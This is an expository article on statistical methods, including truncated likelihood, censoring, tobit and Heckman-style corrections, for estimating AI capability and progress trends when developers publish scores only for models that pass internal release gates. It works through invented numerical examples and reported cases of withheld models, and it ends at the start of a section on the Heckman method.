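# Correcting AI capability estimates when only models that pass internal release gates are reported

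## What a release gate hides and what can be estimated

AI developers train more models than they release. The public sees test scores mostly for models that passed an internal release gate, and often does not know that the others exist. Capability estimates based on published results therefore rely on a selected sample. Economists have the same problem with wages, which a survey can record only for people who have jobs, and they have developed statistical corrections for it since the 1970s. These corrections require some knowledge of how the sample was selected, and AI developers rarely describe in detail how they decide which models to release.

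### Capability scores and release gates

A capability score summarises how well a model performs on one or more tests. One public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, computed from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses this overlap to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the rest. A model gets a higher score if it does well on the harder ones. The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, so only differences between models carry meaning. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores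 are not directly comparable with the public ones.

A release gate is the developer's internal rule for deciding whether to release a trained model and report its scores, though in practice the developer may decide informally over a few meetings. A developer may hold a model back because it is too weak to be worth releasing, is too dangerous, is not ready yet, or needs more hardware per answer than customers would pay for. Some models were never candidates for release. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release.

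A gate that holds back weak models is a floor gate. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a documented case. Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had delayed its flagship model because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially. Lesser models in the Llama family had come out in April 2025, while Behemoth slipped to June and then to the autumn or later. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* reports that people inside Meta questioned whether the gains over earlier versions were large enough to justify a public release. This detail matters most for estimation, since it describes a floor set relative to the company's previous models, which rises as they improve. Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed the release over underwhelming internal performance, according to New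 York Times reporting relayed in Business Ghana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. The accounts of Behemoth come from unnamed sources, but a Meta spokesperson said on the record that the company had not released everything it had developed.

A ceiling gate holds back models that the developer judges too capable to release safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, explains one such decision. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, above all its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A small group of partners got access for defensive security work. Anthropic added in a footnote that its formal safety policy had not required this decision, so even an outsider who had read the policy closely could not have worked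 out where the ceiling was.

Mythos Preview is also unusual because Anthropic published its scores without making the model generally available. It was the first time Anthropic had issued a system card for such a model. For estimation, the gate on scores matters more than the gate on the model, but in most cases developers release both or withhold both.

More recent evidence suggests that ceiling gates now hide a good deal of capability. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But ten days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal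 company data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese-language report on his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists three unreleased models that scored 175.8 (August), 181.8 (September) and 186.3 (November) on Anthropic's index. The company's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4.

### Four things one might want to know

Suppose a developer has trained 100 models whose scores on a capability index follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 150 and standard deviation 10. About two thirds of the models score between 140 and 160, and the best typically scores about 175. All the worked examples use this invented population. For now, suppose also that the tests measure capability without error.

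The following table shows the expected values that an outsider would observe from the released models alone under a floor gate at 150, a ceiling gate at 165, or both.

| Gate | Models released | Average released score | Best released score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150.0 | 175 |
| Floor at 150 | 50 | 158.0 | 175 |
| Ceiling at 165 | 93 | 148.6 | 164 |
| Floor at 150 and ceiling at 165 | 43 | 156.2 | 164 |

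With both limits in place, the released average overestimates the average over all 100 models by 6 points, while the best released score underestimates the best model in existence by 11 points. The same filter produces errors in opposite directions, so whether published scores overstate AI capabilities depends on which capability is meant. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand, and four estimands matter here.

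A customer choosing a product wants to know the true capability of one reported model. In the example, the gate does not distort this estimate because the scores contain no error. Real scores do contain error, so a model whose true capability is 149 can clear a floor of 150 by chance, and the developer then reports the inflated score. The problem is worse if the developer picks the best of several attempts, as some did by privately testing variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes.

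*The average over all trained models.* Someone who wants to know what a typical training run yields needs this figure. The error in the released average has a simple exact form. Write $\theta$ for a model's capability, and let $R = 1$ if the developer released the model and $R = 0$ if not. Then

$$E[\theta \mid R=1] - E[\theta] = P(R=0)\,\big(E[\theta \mid R=1] - E[\theta \mid R=0]\big).$$

The bias equals the share of models withheld times the gap between the average released model and the average withheld one. In the last row of the table, the developer withheld 57 of the 100 models, and these average about 145, roughly 11 points below the released ones. Multiplying 0.57 by 11 gives the 6-point error. Outsiders usually don't know the share withheld or the size of the gap.

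The phrase "all trained models" is also ambiguous. Anthropic noted in the Mythos Preview system card that it takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, and that versions without safeguards exist alongside the final one. The average changes depending on whether these count as one model or a dozen, and that choice is a matter of definition, not statistics.

Forecasters care most about the trend over time or compute. Epoch AI, for instance, tracks the best score on its index over time, and found that this score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years of its data as over the two years before. A gate's effect on the trend depends on whether its floor moves. Suppose that the developer trains a second hundred models a year later, with a mean of 160 and the same spread. If the floor stays at 150, the released average rises only from 158.0 to 162.9, about half the true gain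 of 10 points. If the floor rises to 160 along with the models, the released average goes from 158 to 168, which is still too high but shows the true gain. The questions people reportedly asked about Behemoth look more like a moving floor, because they concerned gains over earlier versions.

Selective release can also bias trends over compute. If a developer spends heavily on a training run, gets a disappointing model and shelves it, the public data omit a point that would have shown a poor return on compute, so the fitted line is too steep.

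*The best model in existence.* People worried about what AI systems can do inside the companies need this estimand, because a model can have effects without being public. Anthropic's staff used the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios. Mills also pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. A floor gate does not distort estimates of the best model's capability, since that model passes. A fixed ceiling gate distorts them badly. In the example, the best released score would stay just under 165 in the second year while the best model in existence went from about 175 to about 185, so public scores would appear to plateau. According to Mills's sources, people at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing future frontier models, which would produce this pattern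 in real data.

### Three ways for data to go missing

The table was based on the assumption that the developer applied a cut-off to the capability score. Statisticians distinguish this from two similar situations, and each requires different methods.

Under truncation, units on one side of a threshold are missing from the data, and even their number is unknown. With the floor gate at 150, an outsider sees 50 scores, all above 150, and cannot tell directly whether the developer discarded 50 models or 5,000.

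Under censoring, the outsider knows that the units beyond the threshold exist but not their exact outcomes. If the developer had announced "we trained 100 models, and 50 of them fell below 150", the outsider would have 50 partial observations in addition to the same 50 scores. That announcement alone would fix the median of the population at 150, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

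Incidental selection is selection on a variable other than the outcome but correlated with it, such as serving cost. Suppose the developer releases the cheaper half of its 100 models without looking at the capability index. If cost and capability were unrelated, the released average would still be 150 and would need no correction. If their correlation is 0.5, because larger models tend to be both more capable and more expensive to serve, the released average falls to about 146. The released scores alone don't reveal this drop, because a cut-off on cost leaves a smooth curve that looks like an ordinary sample from a slightly weaker population. A cut-off on the score itself would leave a sharp edge, with many models just above 150 and none below.

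Most real gates probably fall under incidental selection. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its cybersecurity capabilities, which correlate with general capability but are not the same as a score on a general index. Behemoth is closer to plain truncation because the complaint was about performance, but Meta's staff were looking at internal results, which may not rank models in the same order as a public index.

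### Withheld for good, or only late

An unreleased model here is one that the developer has trained but not released by the date of the analysis. The date matters because many such models are released later. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. About three and a half months later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, although it had at first considered such models too dangerous to release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but a version of Astra was on the market by November. By contrast, Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although the model scored roughly 1.5 points higher than the company's Mythos 5 on the internal index.

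When progress is fast, delay alone can open a wide gap between public and internal scores. According to figures reported by 机器之心, Anthropic's Fable line rose from 169.9 in June to 174.6 in August, or 4.7 points in two months. At that pace, a three-month lag would put public scores about 7 points behind internal ones. The gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best released one was 6.9 points in early December. Delay could therefore explain the entire gap, so the gap doesn't prove that Anthropic intends to withhold its strongest models.

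Analysts estimating the average capability of all trained models can partly correct for late reporting by waiting for more scores. Waiting doesn't help them estimate the capability of the best model in existence, because a newer model will have replaced it by the time its score arrives. Trends are an intermediate case. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted OpenAI's models by release date and left its unreleased internal model out of the fitted line. (Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.) If every model waits equally long for release, a plot like this has the right slope but dates each advance too late. If waits grow longer as models become more dangerous, progress will look slower by release date than by training date.

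The two categories are also hard to tell apart at the time. Outsiders first heard that Behemoth was delayed by some months. According to later reporting, Meta stopped testing the model once its new Superintelligence Lab had started work. Mythos-class models, by contrast, were first considered too dangerous to release and later went on sale.

### What a larger sample would fix

It is tempting to think that enough published scores would make the problem go away. Three terms from statistics explain when that is true.

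An estimator, meaning a recipe for turning data into an estimate, is unbiased if its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, whatever the sample size. It is consistent if it converges on the truth as the sample grows. An estimator can be consistent but biased, as when the highest released score is used to estimate where a ceiling gate lies. With 100 trained models and a ceiling at 165, the estimate will be about 164. It can never be too high, so the estimator is biased. With 10,000 trained models, though, the highest released score will typically be within a hundredth of a point of 165, so the estimator is consistent. The average released score, used as an estimate of the average over all models, has neither property. Under the floor gate at 150, it comes out 8 points too high whether 50 models are released or 50,000.

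A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions would determine it in an unlimited sample. If it is not identified, no estimator of it can be consistent. Suppose one developer trained 100 models from the bell curve above and released the 50 that scored over 150, while another trained only 50 models, which happen to be spread like the upper half of that curve, and released them all. Their published scores would look the same however many models each of them trained, yet the average across all trained models is 150 for the first developer and 158 for the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires either an assumption, such as that capabilities follow a full bell curve, or information from inside the company.

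### How much outsiders know about the rest

Outsiders can have more or less information about the unreleased models. At the lowest level, they have none. Anthropic described roughly this situation when it introduced its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, writing that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. The data are then truncated, and any correction for the missing models has to rely on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

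At the next level of disclosure, outsiders know how many unreleased models there are. They can then calculate the share withheld, one of the two factors in the bias formula, and set limits on the average even when they know none of the withheld scores. Real disclosures seldom give this number. Meta said that it had not released everything, which establishes only that the number is above zero. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, Model 1 and Model 2. But the company also mentioned "many" exploratory versions, so two is not the full count.

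At a still higher level of information, outsiders know some characteristics of each unreleased model, such as its training date, compute or pretraining loss. They can then model the release decision by comparing released and unreleased models. The Heckman method, the best-known correction for incidental selection, needs this kind of data, which developers have only begun to provide. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and wrote that the decision had taken some thought because competitors can see from the figures where the company stands. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and remarked that labs rarely share such data.

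In the most informative case, outsiders have capability scores for at least some unreleased models, as they now do for three of Anthropic's. They can then estimate the gap between released and withheld models directly, or test a correction against known scores. But the developer chooses which scores to disclose. Anthropic's three models were picked for a chart, and one of them is the strongest the company has in internal use. They are therefore not a random sample of everything it trained in 2026, and they are better evidence about its best model than about its average one.

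Some outsiders also have access to more evidence than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, had extensive access to internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but a reader who wanted to redo the estimate would have less evidence than METR had.

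## Truncation corrections when the gate is set on the reported score

An outsider who sees only released scores can correct for the missing ones if the developer released every model above some score and none below it, and if the scores of all trained models follow a known type of curve, usually the bell curve. The outsider can then estimate the hidden part of the curve from the shape of the visible part, as statisticians have done since the 1890s. The method is mathematically sound, but with a few dozen models the random error of the corrected estimate can exceed the bias that the correction removes.

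### The mean and spread of released scores

We model a trained model's score as $Y = \mu + \sigma Z$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all trained models' scores and $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). $\phi(x)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below $x$. A floor at score $c$ passes the models with $Z > \alpha$, where $\alpha = (c-\mu)/\sigma$.

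Among the models that pass, $Z$ has density $\phi(z)/(1-\Phi(\alpha))$. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Because the derivative of $\phi(z)$ is $-z\phi(z)$, the integral of $z\phi(z)$ from $\alpha$ upwards is simply $\phi(\alpha)$, and the mean follows:

$$E[Y \mid Y>c] = \mu + \sigma\lambda(\alpha), \qquad \lambda(\alpha) = \frac{\phi(\alpha)}{1-\Phi(\alpha)}.$$

The quantity $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio, the normal density divided by the normal probability of being selected. For the variance, integration by parts gives $E[Z^2 \mid Z>\alpha] = 1+\alpha\lambda$. Subtracting the squared mean $\lambda^2$ leaves

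$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid Y>c] = \sigma^2\,\big[1-\lambda(\lambda-\alpha)\big].$$

The bracket always lies between 0 and 1, so a floor always narrows the spread.

In the invented population, with mean 150 and standard deviation 10, a floor at 155 gives $\alpha = 0.5$. The standard normal density at $\alpha$ is 0.352 and 31% of models pass, so $\lambda$ is 1.141 and the released models average 161.4. The bracketed term in the variance formula is 0.268, so their standard deviation is 5.2.

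For a ceiling at $C$, with $\beta = (C-\mu)/\sigma$, the same steps give a mean of $\mu - \sigma\phi(\beta)/\Phi(\beta)$. With both limits, the mean is

$$\mu + \sigma\,\frac{\phi(\alpha)-\phi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)-\Phi(\alpha)}.$$

| Gate | Models released | Average released score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150.0 | 10.0 |
| Floor at 155 | 31 | 161.4 | 5.2 |
| Ceiling at 160 | 84 | 147.1 | 7.9 |
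| Floor at 155 and ceiling at 160 | 15 | 157.3 | 1.4 |

An outsider who relied on the last row could overestimate the average by 7 points. They could also think the developer's training runs are far more predictable than they are, because the 15 released models are so alike.

### What a gate does to a trend

Suppose the mean of all trained models rises by 10 points a year while the spread stays at 10. With the floor held fixed, the derivative of the released mean with respect to $\mu$ is $1-\lambda(\lambda-\alpha)$, the same bracketed term as in the variance formula. With a floor at 155 and a true mean of 150, the released mean rises by only 0.27 points for each point the true mean rises.

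As the models improve, more of them clear the floor and this fraction rises towards 1. With a fixed floor, the released trend is therefore flattened at first and steepens later, so steady progress looks like acceleration. The table shows the released average over four years in which the true average rises from 150 to 180 in equal steps.

| Gate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
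| None | 150.0 | 160.0 | 170.0 | 180.0 |
| Floor fixed at 155 | 161.4 | 165.1 | 171.4 | 180.2 |
| Floor at 155 for two years, then rising 10 a year | 161.4 | 165.1 | 175.1 | 185.1 |
| Floor raised to 165 in year 2, then fixed | 161.4 | 171.4 | 175.1 | 181.4 |
| Ceiling fixed at 160 | 147.1 | 152.0 | 154.7 | 156.3 |

With the fixed floor, the yearly gains are 3.7, 6.3 and 8.8 points. If the developer starts raising the floor in year 3, the gain jumps from 3.7 to 10 in a single year, even though training has not changed. A floor that stops rising has the opposite effect, and a fixed ceiling makes steady progress look like a plateau.

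A moving gate can also hide a real acceleration. Suppose the true average rises by 5 points in one year and 10 in the next, and the developer raises the floor from 155 to 160 in the first year and then leaves it there. The released average goes from 161.4 to 166.4 to 170.1, so its yearly gain falls from 5 points to 3.7 even though the true gain doubles.

The gate biases regressions of capability on compute in a similar way. A model trained with little compute passes a fixed floor only if it turned out unusually well, so reported scores at the low-compute end are too high on average and the fitted line is too flat. If the logarithm of compute is normally distributed and explains half of the variance in capability, a floor at 155 cuts the fitted slope to 42% of its true value. A tenfold increase in compute that actually adds 10 points would appear to add about 4. The course notes *Tobit and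 sample-selection models* show the same flattening in simulated data.

The fitted line of score against compute becomes too steep when a developer withholds only high-compute models that score below expectations. Meta's Llama 2-34B is a rough example. Epoch AI marks it as unreleased and scores it at 102.9, slightly below the 103.4 of the much smaller Llama 2-13B. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scores rise by about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute across all four Llama 2 models, but by about 18 across the three released ones. The 34B model's uncertainty interval runs from 80 to 110, so this example shows the direction of the bias but little about its size.

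The slope on compute also affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their calculation divides by the slope on log compute, so a slope estimate that is too flat inflates the estimated rate of progress. They took slopes from three families of Llama models. The steepest implied a fourfold yearly improvement and the flattest a twentyfold one.

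### The Epoch index as an example

Public trend lines are based almost entirely on reported models. Epoch AI estimated that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. It started with 149 models dated from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept only the 17 that beat every earlier model. The best fit was two joined straight lines, rising by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards.

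Epoch AI checked the result by repeatedly drawing random samples from its dataset and refitting the lines. The middle 90% of the estimates ran from 6 to 11 points a year before the break and from 13 to 18 after it. Those ranges reflect uncertainty about which reported models happened to be in the data, but don't account for models that nobody reported.

A release floor would have distorted this trend little, because a model too weak to release would rarely have set a record. Ceilings and delays could have distorted it more. If the true frontier rises by $g$ points a year and public models trail it by $L$ years, the public frontier rises by $g(1 - dL/dt)$ points a year, so a shrinking delay looks like faster progress. To produce the whole 2024 acceleration from constant progress, the delay would have had to shrink by about 17 months between April 2024 and December 2025. The delays documented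 so far are much shorter, such as the three and a half months between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5. Changing delays might explain part of the acceleration, but probably not most of it.

The data also went through different filters at different times. At least seven models in the dataset are marked as unreleased, which means developers published their scores without releasing the models. Five of them, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, date from December 2021 to April 2022. Epoch AI also applies its own filter, including a model in the index only if it has at least four benchmark scores.

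Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) analyses four versions of the data: record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available each day, and an interpolation between records so that frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Three of the four capability measures showed acceleration, and the broad conclusions held for all four versions of the data. This is good evidence that the acceleration isn't an artefact of release frequency, but weaker evidence that it isn't an artefact of release gates, because all four versions start from the same reported models.

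Even without a gate, short series of frontier scores produce false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. A gate that moved during the period would raise that rate.

### Correcting the estimate with a truncated likelihood

The statistician Francis Galton, who wanted to study heredity in horses, was probably the first person to attempt this kind of correction. In 1897 he examined the official speeds of American trotters in *An examination into the registered speeds of American trotting horses*. A horse qualified for the register by trotting a mile in no more than 2 minutes 30 seconds while pulling a cart and driver (Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*). Nobody recorded the slower horses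 or even counted them. Galton assumed that the times of all horses followed a normal curve and estimated its mean and standard deviation from the registered times.

Karl Pearson was dissatisfied with Galton's estimates. He and Alice Lee later matched the moments of the visible data (such as its average and spread) to those of a truncated curve. In 1931 R. A. Fisher applied maximum likelihood, now the standard method, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

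The ordinary likelihood of a score $y_i$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. But the outsider could only have seen a score above the floor, so the analyst divides this height by the probability that a model passes. Taking logarithms and adding up over the released models gives

$$\log L(\mu,\sigma) = \sum_i \left[\log\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \log\sigma - \log\!\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right)\right].$$

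A computer then searches for the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that give the highest total. Without the last term, the best $\mu$ would be the average of the released scores. The last term grows as $\mu$ falls, so the estimate is lower than that average.

With a known floor and a normal population, the likelihood is highest where the truncated mean and variance formulas match the released sample, so one can do the calculation by hand. Suppose that the 31 released models have exactly the expected average of 161.4 and standard deviation of 5.2. Their average is 6.41 points above the floor, and their variance of 26.8 divided by the square of 6.41 is 0.653. In the formulas, this ratio depends only on $\alpha$, and 0.653 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. The average excess over the floor equals $\sigma(\lambda-\alpha)$, or $0.641\sigma$, so $\sigma$ is 10. The floor is half a standard deviation above the population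 mean, so that mean is 150.

The correction recovers the mean exactly because the example uses an idealised sample. A ratio of 0.57 would have given an estimated mean of 155, and a ratio of 0.72 would have given about 143. In real samples of 31 models, the ratio varies by roughly 0.18 in either direction. In a few per cent of such samples it will exceed 1, and then no best estimate exists, because the likelihood keeps increasing as the assumed mean falls without limit.

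If the floor $c$ is sharp but the developer has not announced it, the analyst can treat it as a third unknown. Raising $c$ makes every observed score more likely until $c$ reaches the lowest released score, which it cannot exceed. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the lowest released score. With 31 released models, this estimate will be about 0.3 points above the true floor on average. That error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of models, much faster than the error in the mean, so not knowing the floor adds very little error to the correction.

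To estimate a trend, the analyst uses truncated regression, replacing $\mu$ with $a + bx_i$, where $x_i$ is a model's training date or the logarithm of its compute, and estimating $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$ together. This can be more precise than the single-year calculation if the floor stays fixed while models improve, because most later models clear the floor, which makes $\sigma$ easier to estimate.

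Economists needed truncated regression to analyze social experiments. *The Evaluation of Results from Truncated Samples* (Hausman and Wise, 1976) studied the New Jersey Income Maintenance Experiment, which had left out families with incomes above a limit, so the limit acted like a ceiling gate. Well-educated workers entered the sample only if they earned unusually little, which made education seem to raise earnings by less than it did. *Social Experimentation, Truncated Distributions, and Efficient Estimation* (Wise and Hausman, 1977) returned to efficient estimation from such samples. According to *Computationally and Statistically Efficient Truncated Regression* (2020), Hausman and Wise showed that the maximum likelihood estimate is consistent if the assumptions hold.

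### How much a count of withheld models helps

Under censoring, the outsider also knows how many models were withheld, so the likelihood doesn't need to be divided by the probability of clearing the floor. Each released model contributes the normal density at its score, and each withheld model contributes $\Phi((c-\mu)/\sigma)$, the probability of scoring below the floor.

In the example, if the developer had announced that it withheld 69 models, outsiders could have inferred almost directly that the floor is half a standard deviation above the mean, because 69% of a normal curve lies below that point. The analyst would not have to infer the floor's position from the fragile variance ratio.

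The next table compares the two situations for 100 trained models. The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error. The figures come from large-sample formulas, so they are approximate when there are few models.

| Floor | Models released | Bias of the plain average | Standard error, count unknown | Standard error, count known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 84 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
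| 150 | 50 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| 155 | 31 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 1.7 |

When the floor is 155 and the number of models that failed the gate is unknown, the truncation correction replaces a bias of 11 points with a standard error of about 14, which is no improvement. If the developer reports that number, the standard error falls below 2 points. Without it, an outsider would need about 1,500 released models to get the standard error down to 2 points, and Epoch AI's dataset of 149 models contains only 16 from Anthropic.

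Knowing the standard deviation would also help. If the analyst could take the value of 10 from another source, such as a developer that had disclosed all its training runs, the standard error in the last row would fall from 13.9 to 3.5 even without a count. The weak point would then be the assumption that both developers' models vary equally.

The tobit model is a regression model for censored data. The economist James Tobin developed it in a 1958 study of household spending on durable goods. Many households in his data had bought none, but he knew their incomes, so he could include them in the regression as cases at or below zero. To fit a tobit trend in AI capability, an analyst similarly needs to know how many models were withheld and the training date or compute of each.

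*Tobit and sample-selection models* uses wage data on 753 women, 428 of whom had jobs, as an example. An ordinary regression on the working women estimated the value of an extra year of education at $0.48 an hour. The tobit model, which included the other 325 women at a wage of zero, estimated it at $0.64. This comparison relies on the tobit assumption that a single variable determines both whether a woman works and how much she earns. For AI, the equivalent assumption is that the reported score alone determines release, which the Heckman method does not require.

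### Where the correction breaks

*Tobit and sample-selection models* warns that results from truncated or censored data depend more heavily on the assumed distribution than ordinary regressions do. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, is an extreme case. Above its centre it declines exponentially, and an exponential decline has the same shape from any starting point. With the same scale, scores above a floor of 155 would therefore look identical whether the population was centred on 150 or 120, and no sample of them could show which. An analyst who wrongly assumed a bell curve would get a ratio near 1 and an estimated mean far below the truth, or no estimate at all.

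Real collections of trained models may be even less regular, because they include exploratory versions. If a developer had 200 small experimental models scoring around 110, they would form a separate hump in the distribution, and almost none would reach 155. The truncated likelihood would then at best recover the mean of the main hump. That mean is more useful for some purposes, but it isn't the average over all trained models.

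The threshold for inclusion can be blurred, as it may have been in Galton's data. In *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, Pearson reported signs that the register had admitted some horses slightly over the time limit, or that owners had not pressed their horses to go much faster than the limit required. An AI developer might similarly make an exception for a cheap model or one with an unusual skill. Random error in the test scores also blurs the threshold.

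When the analyst estimates the floor from the lowest released score, a single model released slightly below the real floor can undo nearly all of the correction. For example, if 31 models clear a floor of 155 and one more is released at 150, the estimated floor drops to 150 and few models seem to be missing. The estimated mean is then about 160.5, barely below the plain average of the 32 scores, which is 161.1. The correction should have lowered the estimate to about 150.

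**Different thresholds at different developers.** Suppose two developers each train 100 models from the invented population, one with a floor at 145 and the other with a floor at 160. They release about 69 and 16 models, and the pooled average is 157.0. An analyst who assumes a common floor at 145 gets a corrected mean of 153.5, which removes only half the bias. With enough data, the analyst can correct for this by dividing each score's likelihood by the probability of passing that developer's own floor. But the analyst has to estimate each additional floor from one developer's releases and, if the floor moves with each generation of models, from the few models in that generation.

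A narrow gate makes the full population of scores hard to estimate, even when the gate's limits are known. Between a floor of 155 and a ceiling of 160, the bell curve is almost a straight line, and the 15 released scores are spread almost evenly. Their standard deviation is 1.43, close to the 1.44 of a uniform distribution over the same range, so very different populations would fit them about equally well.

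### Gates of unknown shape

Developers look at many tests, so a real gate may be a complicated region in a space of scores. Daskalakis and colleagues studied a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, one for each test, with a gate of any shape. They assumed that the analyst has a membership oracle, meaning a way to check whether any combination of scores would pass. For AI, the oracle would be a developer that truthfully answers hypothetical questions about its release rule.

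The algorithm starts from the average and spread of the released scores. At each step it draws artificial models from the current guess until one passes the gate, compares this model with a real released one, and adjusts the guess to reduce the difference. After a change of variables, the likelihood has a single optimum, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a wrong answer. The number of samples it needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, measured in standard deviations of the original population, is roughly proportional to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

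This is the same rate as without truncation. The earlier table looks worse because of a constant that depends on the share of models that pass. With one test and a floor at 155, the corrected mean needs about 60 times as many released models as an ordinary average to reach the same precision.

If the gate can have any shape and the analyst doesn't know it, estimation is impossible. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for a single test and an unlimited sample. Their argument can be translated into two developers with opposite gates:

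- The first trains models with a mean of 150. It releases all those above 155 and a shrinking share of those below, such as 37% at a score of 145 and 14% at 135.
- The second trains models with a mean of 160. It releases all those below 155 and a shrinking share of those above, such as 37% at 165 and 14% at 175.

Two developers each release 62% of their models, and their published scores follow the same distribution, centred on 155. One developer's soft floor makes its published average 5 points too high, while the other's soft ceiling makes its average 5 points too low. An outsider with a million scores from each could not tell which developer had the floor. The formal proof uses fixed gates that pass or block each exact score according to a random draw made in advance. No developer would adopt such a rule, but a committee that usually holds back weak models has the same effect.

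Estimation becomes possible again if the unknown gate is simple. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, measured simplicity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of shapes can separate in every possible way. For intervals, which include any combination of one floor and one ceiling, it is 2. The required sample grows roughly as

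$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{\varepsilon} + \frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The second term is the usual amount of data needed to estimate a normal distribution. The first is the amount needed to find the gate, which is much smaller when the target error is small. This is consistent with the earlier result that the lowest released score quickly settles on a sharp floor. The method is also similar. For each guess at the population, it chooses the gate that contains all the released scores and as little else as possible, then compares the guesses by how well they fit.

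Kontonis and colleagues constructed a family of complicated gates for which the number of samples needed to estimate the mean, even to within one standard deviation, grows exponentially with the number of tests. Later work has focused on faster algorithms and other distributions. In *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (2024), Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis extended the theory to some non-normal populations and to regression with an unknown gate. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gave an efficient method for gates that combine a fixed number of straight cut-offs across several tests.

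*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) has the result closest to a capability trend. It estimates a regression line when the gate passes only scores in certain unknown ranges, provided the analyst can put an upper limit on the number of ranges. Such a gate might pass small, cheap models and flagships but nothing in between. The explanatory variables, such as date and compute, no longer have to follow a normal distribution, but the random variation around the line still does.

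Kouridakis and colleagues also showed that two of their conditions are unavoidable. First, the released models must vary enough in the explanatory variables. If they had all used the same compute, for instance, no method could estimate the slope on compute. Second, the share of trained models that pass must stay above some minimum, because the number of samples required grows without limit as this share approaches zero. Their method takes such a minimum as given, but developers rarely publish the counts an outsider would need to calculate one.

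## The Heckman two-step when the gate is set on something else

Selection is incidental when a developer holds models back for reasons that only correlate with capability, such as a safety finding, a high serving cost or a crowded launch calendar. Truncation corrections do not apply in this case. The economist James Heckman developed the standard correction for it in the 1970s. His method models the release decision alongside the score and estimates how strongly the two are linked, but it requires data on the unreleased models.

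### From wages to release decisions

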